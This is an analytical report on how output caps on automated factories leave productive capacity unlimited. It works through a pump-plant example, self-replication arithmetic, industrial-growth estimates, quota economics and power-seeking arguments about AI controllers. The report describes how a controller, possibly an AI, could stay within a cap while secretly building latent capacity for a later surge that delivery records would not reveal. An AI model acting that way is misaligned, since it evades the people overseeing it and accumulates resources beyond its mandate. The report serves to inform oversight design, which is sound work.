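# Limiting productive capacity as well as output in automated manufacturing

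## What an output cap leaves unlimited

An output cap limits how many units of a good a producer may make or deliver in a period. Governments and cartels have set such caps on oil, milk and cement, usually to prevent a glut or hold up prices. Caps are also an obvious option for automated factories, where outsiders may want assurance that a factory will not make far more of a product than they agreed to. The factory's controller, which may be an AI system, a firm or a state, decides what it makes.

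A controller can obey an output cap and still accumulate machines, tools and parts, because the cap limits only what leaves the factory each month. If the machinery doubles while the cap is in force, the factory can deliver about twice as much once its controller stops obeying. The amount of machinery therefore matters at least as much as the monthly output to anyone who relies on the cap as a safeguard.

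### Flows and stocks

Economists and accountants distinguish flows from stocks, and an output cap limits only a flow. In the United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international rulebook for national accounts, stocks measure value at a point in time and flows measure changes in value over a period. The pumps that leave a factory during March are a flow, while the machines on its floor at midnight on 31 March are a stock. A limit on pumps per month therefore can't be converted into a limit on the number of machines without information about what the machines can do and what they are doing.

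In *Precedents for Defining Capital*, the American economist Irving Fisher based his definition entirely on time: capital is a stock of wealth existing at an instant, and income is a flow through a period. In his example from *The nature of capital and income*, a house standing today is capital, and the shelter or rent it yields is income. Some of Fisher's contemporaries complained that this definition made "capital" a synonym for wealth. The complaint is partly fair when the aim is to limit a factory, because a warehouse full of finished pumps is capital in Fisher's sense but can't make a pump. This report therefore uses "capital stock" more narrowly, to mean the machines, tooling and plant that exist at a given moment, which is closer to the usage of writers who reserved "capital" for the tools of production.

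Good enough records of a factory's flows would in principle reveal its machinery, because the United Nations chapter requires that flows account for every change between two measurements of a stock. To work out how many machines a factory has, an inspector would start from an earlier count, add the machines built and bought since then, and subtract those sold and scrapped. Even ten years of perfect records of monthly pump deliveries would supply none of these five numbers.

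Productive capacity is the most a production system could make in a period, regardless of how much it makes now. It is easy to confuse with output because both are measured in the same units, such as pumps per month. The US Federal Reserve's capacity estimates for American industry are meant to capture what its *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* calls "sustainable maximum output". This is the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough inputs to run its existing equipment. The utilization rate is an index of actual output divided by an index of capacity.

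Capacity utilization is normally well below 100 percent. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Industrial Production Unexpectedly Drops 0.4% In October* (2026), American manufacturing ran at 76.0 percent of capacity in October 2026, so nearly a quarter of its capacity went unused without anyone concealing it. Output can also change much faster than the equipment behind it. The same release reports that utilities' output rose 4.4 percent in September and fell 4.3 percent in October. Utilities could not have added and removed that much equipment in two months, so the swings came from how heavily they used what they had.

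Under an output cap, the capacity that matters most is latent capacity, which is not producing the capped good now but could be switched to it. This includes idle machines and machines making other products, if they could make the capped good instead. A surge is the rise in output that results when the controller switches latent capacity to the capped good. In a conventional factory, a surge also requires more workers, and hiring and training a second shift takes time and attracts notice. Automation removes much of this constraint because the controller that runs the first hundred machines can usually run a second hundred.

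### The pump plant

Suppose a controller may deliver at most 1,000 pumps a month. Its plant has 200 identical machines, each of which can either make 10 pumps a month or spend five months building a copy of itself. Materials and power are available, and machines do not wear out. The plant needs only 100 machines to meet the cap.

Its productive capacity is thus 2,000 pumps a month, and half of that is latent. Nothing in the cap forbids this, and there may be an innocent explanation. The plant may be older than the cap, or the extra machines may be insurance against breakdowns. (A cap can also discourage a producer from paying for machines it cannot use, though how far it does so depends on what the controller wants and what machines cost.)

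How the other hundred machines are used greatly affects the plant but not its deliveries. The two columns below show the plant over five months, the first with the spare machines switched off and the second with all of them building.

| | Spare machines idle | Spare machines building |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps delivered each month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pumps delivered over five months | 5,000 | 5,000 |
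| Machines making pumps | 100 | 100 |
| Machines at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Machines after five months | 200 | 300 |
| Capacity after five months, pumps per month | 2,000 | 3,000 |

An official who receives the monthly delivery figure sees the first two rows, which are identical. They would stay identical in the sixth month and the sixtieth as long as the controller kept a hundred machines making pumps, whatever it did with the rest. A plant with only those hundred machines would also report 1,000 pumps, so the official cannot tell from the figure whether a plant is working at its limit or has ten times the machinery it needs.

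National accountants classify the activity in the right-hand column separately. *Output produced for own final use*, from France's statistical office, INSEE, uses that name for goods that a producer makes and keeps, either to consume or to add to its own fixed capital. One of its examples is machine tools built by engineering firms. When the spare machines in the pump plant build more machines, the plant is producing in the full economic sense, because it uses steel, power and machine time to make something valuable. The new machines are not pumps and never leave the building, so a cap on pumps delivered does not limit them, and a cap on pumps made would not either.

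A country's external accounts have a similar gap. According to the United Nations chapter, they leave out whatever happens inside a single unit because they cover only dealings between residents and non-residents. Balance-of-payments statisticians don't need that information. A counter at the factory gate also misses what happens inside, which matters to an official worried about a surge.

### Three forms of build-up

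Finished machines are the plainest form of spare capacity. The hundred spare machines in the pump plant are on the floor, where anyone allowed inside can count them, and they are ready to add to a surge immediately.

Capacity can also build up as tooling and parts, such as moulds, jigs, castings, motors and half-assembled frames. Suppose the spare machines work for four and a half months and then stop, leaving a hundred new machines each a fortnight short of completion. A count of working machines still gives 200. The Federal Reserve's definition would also exclude the unfinished hundred, since it covers only capital already in place. But the controller could have 300 machines after another fortnight's work, while a plant starting from raw steel would need five months.

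Every machine in the pump plant can also build more machines, which keeps the arithmetic simple but hides a difficulty. Most real factories use different equipment to make a product and to make the machines that produce it. A variant of the plant might have a hundred machines that make only pumps and another hundred that can build pump machines but not pumps. On the first day, pump capacity is exactly 1,000 a month, and even an honest and thorough measurement would find no latent capacity, because no other machines could switch to making pumps that afternoon. Five months later, there are a hundred new pump machines and capacity has doubled.

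In a draft paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of goods by placing atoms and molecules one at a time), J. Storrs Hall offers a notation that shows the difference. Hall draws a manufacturing system as a diagram with a point for each kind of machine and arrows for what the machines make. A "product edge" is an arrow for goods that another machine uses as an input or that leave the system. A "capital edge" is an arrow from a machine to the kind of machine it makes. The system is self-replicating if every point has a capital edge running to it from inside the system, even when materials, energy and instructions all come from outside. The pump machine has a capital edge that loops back to itself.

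In Hall's terms, an output cap counts product edges that cross the factory's boundary, while productive capacity builds up along the capital edges. Hall's rough figures illustrate how far capacity could grow with no recorded output. A very simple molecular robot, receiving its instructions by broadcast, would need about 28 hours to copy itself. It would take 60 rounds of copying, or about 69 days, before the population could make products of visible size. Nobody has built such a robot, and Hall chose the numbers to mark out an extreme. If the robots did nothing but copy themselves during those 69 days, their recorded output would be zero throughout. Hall also assumes that the copying machines can switch to another task at any point at full efficiency. That is generous for real equipment, which may need retooling first, but the delay would not add to recorded output.

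People who expected self-copying machines proposed restricting the machinery fairly early. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines separate access to the end products of molecular manufacturing from access to the technology that makes them. Products should be freely available unless they endanger global security, while the means of production should go, where possible, only to responsible parties who have accepted the rules. This is the reverse of an output cap, since it restricts the machinery and leaves the products largely free. The guidelines show that their drafters saw the danger mainly in the machinery, but they are not evidence that such a restriction works, because they were voluntary and concerned a technology that did not yet exist.

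Freitas and Merkle also quote a fictional case, Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep expanding after the war they were built for has ended. One character asks whether some injunction limits them. Each factory is required to stay within its own operational area, but no limit applies to the network as a whole, which continues to consume the planet's minerals while every factory stays within its area.

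A controller can get around a cap in two other ways that resemble building up capacity but need different remedies. It may make more pumps than it is permitted to deliver and store the extras, but a stockpile of 5,000 pumps can be used only once, whereas a machine keeps producing every month. It may also buy pumps from another producer, which gives it more pumps without changing what its own plant can make.

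### Why output records do not show it

Most cheating on a limit leaves evidence. If a producer sells 1,400 pumps and declares 1,000, the 400 undeclared pumps are in use somewhere, and a patient auditor may trace them. The pump plant, however, declares 1,000 and delivers 1,000. Checking every invoice and crate would confirm that figure, and spending more on such audits would only make people more certain of it.

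The failure goes unnoticed because every reported figure is accurate and within the limit. An inspector has no discrepancy to investigate and no false statement to challenge. If the rules cover only output, the controller need not have concealed anything, because nobody asked about the machines.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs* describes the only quarterly source on the capacity of American manufacturing plants, a questionnaire sent to roughly 7,500 establishments. It asks separately about actual production, full production capability and what the plant could produce in a national emergency. The Department of Defense uses the answers to judge whether industry could meet demand in such an emergency. The two capability questions would be redundant if production figures were enough to reveal capacity.

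One instruction to respondents is that their figures for full and emergency production should always equal or exceed actual production. Output is therefore only a minimum estimate of capacity. A plant that delivered 1,000 pumps last month can make at least 1,000 a month, but its deliveries don't show how many more it could make.

An output cap makes a plant's capacity harder for outsiders to estimate. Without a cap, an analyst can look up the plant's busiest month on record and infer that it could probably match that output again. The estimate may be low, but it rises whenever the plant sets a new record. Under a cap of 1,000 units, deliveries stop at 1,000 whether the plant owns a hundred machines or a thousand, so they don't show how much more it could produce.

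Building machines would leave traces outside the delivery record. The plant would draw more electricity than one with half its equipment switched off, and it would take in steel that it never shipped as pumps. Someone who compared its purchases with its deliveries might well notice. But a cap on deliveries does not require the controller to report the plant's purchases, and it gives the inspector no reason to ask for those records. An official who saw only the delivery record would notice nothing unusual until a monthly figure exceeded 1,000, after the surge had begun.

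## How much spare capacity could produce, and how fast

An inspector who has been inside the pump plant and counted its machines can estimate the size of a surge before one happens.

### The surge calculation

The inspector starts by multiplying the number of machines that could make the capped good by what each could make in a month. In the pump plant, 200 machines making 10 pumps each could produce 2,000 pumps a month. The output per machine should be the rate the controller could keep up during a surge, which may be well above the everyday rate if the machines normally sit idle at night.

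Other constraints can hold production below this figure. Machines that have been doing other work may need new tooling, and they make nothing during the changeover. The plant also needs power and feedstock, meaning the castings, steel and bought-in parts that go into a pump. Its possible output in a month is therefore the smallest of these quantities:

- machines × output per machine × the share of the month left after changeover
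- feedstock available ÷ feedstock needed per pump
- energy available ÷ energy needed per pump

The surge ratio is possible output divided by the cap. If the pump plant has plenty of feedstock and power and needs no changeover, its ratio is 2,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2.

Changeover mostly delays a surge. If the hundred spare machines needed half a month of retooling, the plant would make 1,500 pumps in the first month and 2,000 in each month after that. A shortage of feedstock limits output for longer. If suppliers delivered castings for 1,200 pumps a month and the plant had castings for another 3,000 in stock, it could make 2,000 pumps a month for a little under four months. Output would then drop to 1,200 a month, however many machines the plant had.

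Feedstock and power constrain a plant less if its spare machines have been building other machines instead of sitting idle. Idle machines take in no steel and draw little power, so switching them on would require new deliveries and perhaps a larger grid connection. Machines that are already building receive steel and power, and the controller can redirect them to making pumps. Only inputs needed for pumps but not for machines, such as a particular seal, would still limit the surge.

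### A year of growth

In the earlier example, each spare machine worked alone on its own copy for five months. The controller can add machines faster by pooling the work. Five machines working together finish a new one in one month, and the new machine can start building straight away. The number of spare machines then grows by 20 percent a month and doubles every 3.8 months.

After 12 months, the hundred spare machines have become about 890. With the hundred that kept making pumps, the plant has about 990 machines and could make 9,900 pumps a month, though its deliveries have never passed 1,000 a month. The table compares this with other ways the same year could go.

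| What happens to the plant over 12 months | Machines | Possible pumps per month | Surge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare machines stay idle | 200 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Spare machines stay idle, controller buys 20 more a month | 440 | 4,400 | 4.4 |
| Each spare machine builds alone | 500 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| Spare machines pool their work | about 990 | about 9,900 | 9.9 |

Buying and pooled building each add 20 machines in the first month. After three months the plant that buys has 260 machines and the plant that builds has about 273, so counting machines would hardly distinguish them. By the twelfth month the plant that buys is still adding 20 a month, while the plant that builds is adding nearly 150. An inspector who wants to project future capacity therefore needs to know where the new machines come from as well as how many there are.

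The harm from a surge also depends on the response time, which runs from the start of the surge until someone notices and stops it. If the plant with 990 machines surged for three months, it would make 26,700 pumps more than the cap allows, or over two years' worth of permitted deliveries. (Working backwards from a tolerable excess to a limit on machines is the subject of "Setting the capacity limit to match the output limit".)

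### Building first and producing later

To produce as many extra pumps as possible by a fixed date, a controller has to decide when to stop building new machines. Each new machine takes five machine-months of work, during which the machines building it could have made 50 pumps. Once finished, it makes 10 pumps a month, so it takes five months to make up for the lost pumps. Building it increases the total only if more than five months remain when it is ready.

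Suppose the controller has 100 free machines and 12 months. If the machines make pumps throughout, they make 12,000. If they spend the first seven months building more machines, there will be 358, which can make about 17,900 pumps in the remaining five months. Stopping the building after six months gives the same total, because the machines built in the seventh month make only enough pumps to replace those not made during that month. Stopping after eight months gives about 17,200 pumps, and building for all twelve gives no extra pumps.

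The advantage of building more machines first depends heavily on the time available, and just as heavily on how much machine time each new machine takes to build. Over 24 months, the same hundred machines yield 24,000 pumps if they make pumps throughout, and about 160,000, nearly seven times as many, if they build more machines first. If each machine took ten machine-months to build, the best plan over 12 months would yield 12,100 pumps, hardly more than building no machines at all. A designer who knows how long a machine must run to replace the output lost in building it can therefore estimate how much time is needed for building to be worthwhile.

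In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall derives a rule for how fast a machine can copy itself. If a machine takes *s* elementary assembly operations to build and has *n* working units that each perform *a* operations a second, it copies itself in *s* ÷ (*n* × *a*) seconds, which Hall calls a generation. Doubling the number of arms does not speed up growth if it also doubles the number of operations needed to build the machine. Adding simpler, faster specialised units does speed up growth, as long as they all stay busy.

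After *k* generations there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> machines. In one further generation they can do work equal to their own combined size, *s* × 2<sup>*k*</sup>. The total time to finish a task of size *S*, counted in generations, is therefore

*k* + *S* ÷ (*s* × 2<sup>*k*</sup>)

Each extra round of copying increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest if the machines stop copying and start on the task when their combined size reaches about 69 percent of the task's size (the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69).

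In Hall's worked example, the simple molecular robot described earlier builds a far more complex factory. Working alone, it would need over 600 years. If the robot and its copies first replicate for 17 generations, there are 131,072 robots after 472 hours, and together they finish the factory in another 42. The whole job takes 21 and a half days, and work on the factory itself starts only after more than nine-tenths of that time has passed.

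The 69 percent figure applies to machines that copy themselves individually, and pooling raises it. Either way, production should fill about the last 1.44 doubling times. For the pump plant that is 5.5 months, which falls between the two equally good stopping points found above.

Economists call a more general result the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a long car journey on which a detour to the motorway saves time. Binder's series of posts on automated industry, discussed below, applies it to a planner who directs investment across a whole economy. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a planner with a long enough horizon should invest in whatever mix of industries grows fastest and redirect production only near the end, whichever good the planner ultimately wants. An inspector who watches the early stages of such a build-up would therefore learn little about what the controller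 means to make.

### Estimates for automated industry

Several writers have tried to estimate how quickly real industry could double if machines did all the work. Such an industry would resemble Hall's full design, which Freitas and Merkle describe as a set of specialist machines that together can make every machine in the set, though none can copy itself alone.

The simplest method compares what factories make in a year with the value of the factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, applies this method to American manufacturing in 2022. The sector added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital that year, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital if all of its output could be used to do so. Factories that ran day and night under capable AI management might be faster, and the note estimates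 roughly a year or less with present physical technology.

They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of manual work a year would take about five months. But a rapidly growing industry must build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and building quickly is expensive. Accounting for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about a year, though they put less weight on this method. Both calculations measure output in dollars, but much of what factories sell is food, medicine and other goods that can't be made into machine tools.

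*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that industrial output could double every few years or even months, and gives a toy example. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build. If automated factories could double their number in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on building more factories, the stock would grow by 75 percent every two years and double about every two and a half years. The example is useful mainly because it separates how fast factories can copy themselves from how many are assigned to copying.

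Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, handles the problem of mixed goods with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 American tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The method amounts to running the pump plant with hundreds of kinds of machine, each needing the products of others.

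Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output about once a year. Making robots and computer chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, since they are a small part of what the economy would have to build. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. If half of output goes to people instead of new capacity, the economy doubles every 20 months.

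Those methods suit factories staffed by people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices and other facilities that only human workers need, substitutes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. Its resulting central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is less secure than the estimate of about a year, because it requires guesses about how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment and whether factories could use production methods from 1947 alongside modern ones.

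The next table converts these doubling times into growth, on the assumption that each rate holds steady.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 4 to 8 months | 2.8 to 8 times | 23 to 512 times |
| Davidson and Hadshar; Binder with full reinvestment | about 1 year | 2 times | 8 times |
| Binder with half reinvested | 20 months | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
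| Toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |

The pump plant, whose spare machines double every 3.8 months, is a little faster than the fastest of these. If they doubled once a year instead, the plant would have 300 machines after 12 months and would take a little over three years to reach 990. Outsiders would have three times as long to discover the same danger.

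An economy-wide figure can also be misleading about a single factory. An economy has to make its own steel, power and machine tools, but a factory can buy them from much larger suppliers, so it may grow much faster for a while. Growth also depends on the starting mix of capacity. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from today's American economy and finds that machinery output could double within months, while doubling electricity output would take about four years, partly because power stations are so expensive to build. The grid connection may well limit a factory expanding in such an economy before the supply of machines does.

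### Bottlenecks and demand

The most common objection to fast estimates is that one slow step can hold up everything else. Matt Clancy's *What If We Could Automate Invention* compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished. Factories have the same problem if, say, a person must fit every seal by hand. Binder replies that automation would free workers from all the other tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That answer is reasonable when the missing input is ordinary labour, but it helps less when the input is a specialised part from a supplier that can't expand. A single plant is more likely than a whole economy to depend on such a part.

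The time needed to install new equipment also limits growth. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, this delay makes little difference if it is short compared with the doubling time, but a long delay largely sets the growth rate, and faster machines then bring only modest gains. If each new machine in the pump plant needed three months of installation before it could work, the plant would have about 440 machines after a year instead of 990.

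Natural resources appear to be a weaker constraint. According to Binder, mining is about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Critics also doubt that anyone would want so many goods. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This answer is persuasive for the first few doublings, but it shows only that people could use the goods. Someone would still have to choose to pay for the factories. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication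 of how likely it is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that growth will fall short of the explosive forecasts by orders of magnitude, even though it also predicts a sharp acceleration in technology. Part of its case is against economic models in which growth comes from new ideas, which does not directly affect Binder's calculation because that calculation assumes no new ideas.

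What is possible matters more to someone judging an output cap than to a forecaster, because the cap is meant to prevent something that may never be tried. Weak demand also protects less than it might seem to, because a factory that builds machines for itself doesn't need customers for them. It needs only steel, power and a controller with some reason to bear the cost.

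## When a controller under an output cap gains from building machines

The controller of the pump plant has no reason to build extra machines if the output cap is permanent, the controller knows this and intends to obey it, its machines never break down, and it values only delivered pumps. A hundred machines are enough to reach the cap. Another machine would use steel without ever adding to deliveries, so the controller wouldn't build it.

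Economists reach the same result for ordinary firms. Osborne and Pitchik (1987), in *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity*, model firms that choose their plant size before they sell. Only firms that expect to negotiate over quotas build capacity that they will leave idle. A firm with a market to itself does not, and neither do two firms that expect to compete.

Real caps rarely meet all of these assumptions. An extra machine has value to the controller if the cap may lapse or rise, if producers with more capacity receive larger quotas, if machines break down, if the controller can never be sure that it has met its target, or if it can sell the machines or values them for their own sake. These reasons justify very different numbers of machines. In the pump plant, the risk of breakdowns might justify twenty or thirty, while a modest chance that the cap will end can justify as many as the controller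 has time to build.

### A cap that may lapse or rise

Under the cap, the spare machines may not make pumps for delivery, so the controller loses no output by using them to build more machines. It uses up only materials. Suppose the materials for one machine are worth 6 pumps to the controller. If the cap lapses with 12 months of production left, an extra machine makes 120 pumps in that time. If the probability of a lapse is *p*, the machine is worth 120*p* pumps on average. The controller gains from building it if 120*p* is more than 6, so *p* must be above 5 percent.

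Because the cap leaves half the plant idle, the controller gives up far fewer pumps to expand it. If the plant had no idle machines, the controller would also give up the 50 pumps that its machines could have made in the time each new one takes to build. It would then give up 56 pumps per machine instead of 6, and building would make sense only if the chance of a lapse were at least 47 percent.

The longer the controller expects to produce after the cap ends, the smaller the chance that justifies building.

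| Months of production after the cap ends | Pumps from one extra machine | Chance of a lapse above which building pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20% |
| 12 | 120 | 5% |
| 36 | 360 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 600 | 1% |

The decision is also close to all-or-nothing. Every new machine takes the same amount of material and has the same expected return, so if the first is worth building, so is the five-hundredth. A controller that puts the chance of a lapse at 4 percent builds nothing, and one that puts it at 6 percent builds as fast as it can. In the earlier example of pooled building, the plant grew from 200 machines to about 990 in a year. At a 10 percent chance of a lapse, those 790 machines would use materials worth 4,740 pumps and return 9,480 pumps on average. An outsider who knows only that the controller thinks a lapse unlikely can't tell whether it will build nothing or build as fast as it can.

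This assumes that the controller values the last pump as much as the first. If buyers would take no more than 5,000 pumps a month, the plant would have no use for more than 500 machines even after the cap lapsed. Raising the cap also gives the controller less reason to build than removing it would. If the cap rose to 2,000 pumps a month, the plant could make them all with the 200 machines it already has.

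The same calculation applies to a controller that may one day break the cap. The probability is then the chance that it will decide to do so, and the time outsiders take to respond replaces the months remaining. If outsiders need three months to notice and stop a surge, an extra machine makes 30 excess pumps, and building it is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 20 percent. If they need six weeks, the chance must be above 40 percent. Quick detection therefore weakens the motive to build as well as limiting the harm, and a penalty for the breach would weaken the motive further.

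### Breakdowns

Even an obedient controller has a reason to own more than a hundred machines if the machines are unreliable. Suppose the controller needs a hundred working machines to deliver its 1,000 pumps, and each machine has a 90 percent chance of working in any given month, independently of the others.

| Machines owned | Chance that at least 100 work |
|---|---|
| 110 | 45% |
| 115 | 89% |
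| 120 | 99.2% |
| 125 | 99.98% |

With 110 machines, 99 work in an average month, so the plant misses its target more often than not. It needs 120 for a 99 percent chance of meeting the target. Each machine beyond that raises the chance by a quickly shrinking amount, starting with less than half a percentage point for the 121st.

How many machines the controller should own depends on what it loses when it misses a delivery. If it loses only the pumps it fails to make, and it plans 12 months ahead, it should stop at 117 machines when building each one uses materials worth 6 pumps. If every month with a shortfall also brings a penalty worth 10,000 pumps, which is ten months of permitted deliveries, it should stop at 127. So even with a penalty this large, the controller gains little from owning more than about a quarter above the 100 machines it runs, provided that machines fail independently.

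A flood or a power cut can stop every machine in a building at once, and ten more machines in the same building would not help. The sensible precaution is a second plant elsewhere, which doubles the number of machines. Someone judging a controller's claim that it needs spare machines for reliability would therefore want to know which kind of failure the spares are meant to cover.

### Quotas that reward capacity

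Many caps apply to several producers, so someone has to divide the total among them. Dividing it according to capacity gives each producer an incentive to enlarge its plant, although it seems fair for larger plants to get larger shares.

Suppose two pump plants with a hundred machines each share a cap of 2,000 pumps a month in proportion to their machines. If one plant adds a machine, its quota rises by about 5 pumps a month. Over a year it gains nearly 60 pumps for materials worth 6 pumps. The other plant has the same incentive, and when it adds machines too, the first plant loses its gain. If the shares last for a year once set, neither plant has a reason to stop until each has 1,000 machines. Each would then have used materials worth 5,400 pumps on new machines and would still deliver 1,000 pumps a month.

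Economists have studied this pattern as semicollusion, in which firms collude on some decisions and compete on others (Steen and Sørgard, 2009, *Semicollusion*). In an early model, firms compete by investing in long-lived capital while agreeing on prices or market shares (Fershtman and Muller, 1986, *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*).

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Two identical firms first choose their capacities, then jointly charge the monopoly price and divide sales in proportion to capacity. Units are scaled so that the firms together sell half a unit, and a unit of capacity costs *c*, which is less than a quarter. Each firm then installs 1 ÷ (16*c*) units of capacity. If *c* is 0.1, they install 1.25 units in total, two and a half times what they use. Cheaper capacity increases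 the unused amount, but each firm always spends half its revenue on capacity.

The firms would earn more without the agreement. At the same cost, each earns 0.0625 if they collude on price and 0.09 if they compete on price as well. But they can't easily abandon the agreement, because once the machines exist, colluding on price is more profitable than competing.

The division by capacity is an assumption in that model, and Osborne and Pitchik replace it with bargaining. In their model, two firms choose capacities and then negotiate quotas, with each firm threatening to undercut the agreed price. They split the gain from avoiding a price war equally. A firm with more capacity can do more damage in such a war, so it can demand a larger quota even if it never uses the extra machines.

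In this model, the firms build more capacity than they need whenever capacity costs less than half the monopoly profit margin, which is the monopoly price minus the unit cost of production. If the margin on a pump were $100, the firms would build idle capacity once the capacity to make one pump cost less than $50. The threshold does not depend on the shape of the demand curve. Bargaining limits the buildup somewhat, because the smaller firm can also disrupt the agreement and therefore earns more per unit of capacity than the larger one. Once each firm could serve the whole market at a price that only covered its costs, more capacity would not improve its terms.

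Osborne and Pitchik think firms in this position are much less likely to agree on capacity than on price. A firm can reverse a price change quickly, but a firm that gives up capacity is left in a weak position if its rival cheats.

An older explanation of idle capacity is that it deters new competitors. Osborne and Pitchik recount a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence in which an established firm installs enough capacity to make entry look unprofitable. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that the threat may not be credible. If a firm earns less from extra output the more its rival produces, it would not want to flood the market after the rival had entered, and the rival can work this out. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer later found that the threat can be credible under other plausible demand conditions. An output cap still weakens the threat, because a capped producer could not flood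 the market without breaking the cap. A controller would therefore have reason to build machines for deterrence mainly when rivals doubt that the cap would hold in a price war.

These models assume two firms with simple costs, and they show that an incentive exists but not how strong it is in practice. "How oil, cement and milk producers built capacity under quotas" covers the evidence from actual quota regimes.

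### Machines worth having for themselves

A cap on pump output may still leave the controller with ordinary commercial reasons to build more pump-making machines. The cap does not limit sales of the machines themselves, so if another factory will pay more for a machine than its materials cost, the controller gains from building it whatever happens to the cap. Until the buyer collects the machine, it adds to the plant's latent capacity. The controller also gains from building machines that can make valves or compressors as well as pumps, because it can use them to make those uncapped goods.

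A controller may also come to value machines for their own sake, as human managers sometimes do, for instance when their pay depends on the size of the business. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained a software agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and when keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A controller that learned its job while its plant was short of machines could make the same mistake with machines. Thorstad points out that many examples of this kind involve very simple systems and that a modern language model could easily explain why hoarding keys is foolish. That makes the error less likely in a capable controller, though a controller that understands its intended goal may still not pursue it.

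### Targets that the controller can never confirm

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that a limited goal may not limit the resources an agent has a use for. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no better use for its time, so it keeps checking and acquiring the means to check.

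In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the number of paperclips to exactly one million. An exact number does not solve the problem, because the agent can never completely rule out that its memory is false or that it hallucinated the paperclips. Continuing to act therefore always looks slightly better to it than stopping.

The argument holds only if, as Bostrom himself says, using extra resources has no relevant cost to the agent. Suppose that missing the target is as bad for the pump controller as losing 1,000 pumps, and that its first count leaves a 1 percent chance of error. A checking machine that catches nine out of ten remaining errors is then worth 9 pumps. A second is worth 0.9, and a third 0.09. If each machine uses materials worth 6 pumps, the controller builds only one. If the materials have no value to the controller, it keeps building machines indefinitely.

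Self-copying machines reduce the effort needed to acquire more resources. Bostrom gives the example of a self-replicating space probe. One successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of many star systems, so it would be worthwhile even if the additional resources were of little use. He also notes that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it has no easy way to gather them or turn them into useful equipment, or if rivals have already taken what is available.

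The wording of the instruction also matters. A plant can satisfy an output cap by delivering nothing, and a controller whose only goal was to comply could be sure of doing so by delivering 990 pumps. It checks endlessly when it is also told to deliver exactly 1,000, or at least 1,000, which is a natural instruction to give a factory.

Deadlines help to some extent. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that long-term investment is less valuable to a controller with a short time horizon and goals that need few resources to fulfil. A controller that must deliver 1,000 pumps by 31 March cannot change that delivery in April, so it has no reason to keep recounting the pumps. It must also deliver again in April, and a vast checking operation might provoke its owners to interfere. That risk to future deliveries could easily outweigh the tiny chance of a miscount.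 The monthly target still gives the controller a reason to keep spare machines in case of breakdowns, but a more modest number of them.

The same guide quotes Steven Pinker's objection that fears of acquisitive AI project the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence. Pinker says that being smart is different from wanting something. Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals can vary independently, but his paperclip agent collects resources because they slightly improve its chance of success, not because it wants to dominate anyone. Pinker's point is still a reason not to assume that every intelligent controller will have such an open-ended goal.

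### Formal results about AI agents

Bostrom's argument is part of a wider claim, instrumental convergence, that some means are useful for almost any end, so many different agents will pursue them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express part of this claim mathematically. They divide the world into regions. The agent acts in each region, its resources determine which actions it can take, and it chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects how much it values the final state.

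For the pump plant, one can treat the factory floor as a region to which the controller is indifferent and the deliveries as the region it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that may need some resources at the start but gives them back and yields more, as solar panels repay the energy spent on making them. They then prove two main results:

- If such a plan fits alongside a best overall plan, at least one best overall plan includes gathering resources from the region to which the agent is indifferent.
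- If the gathered resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes gathering them.

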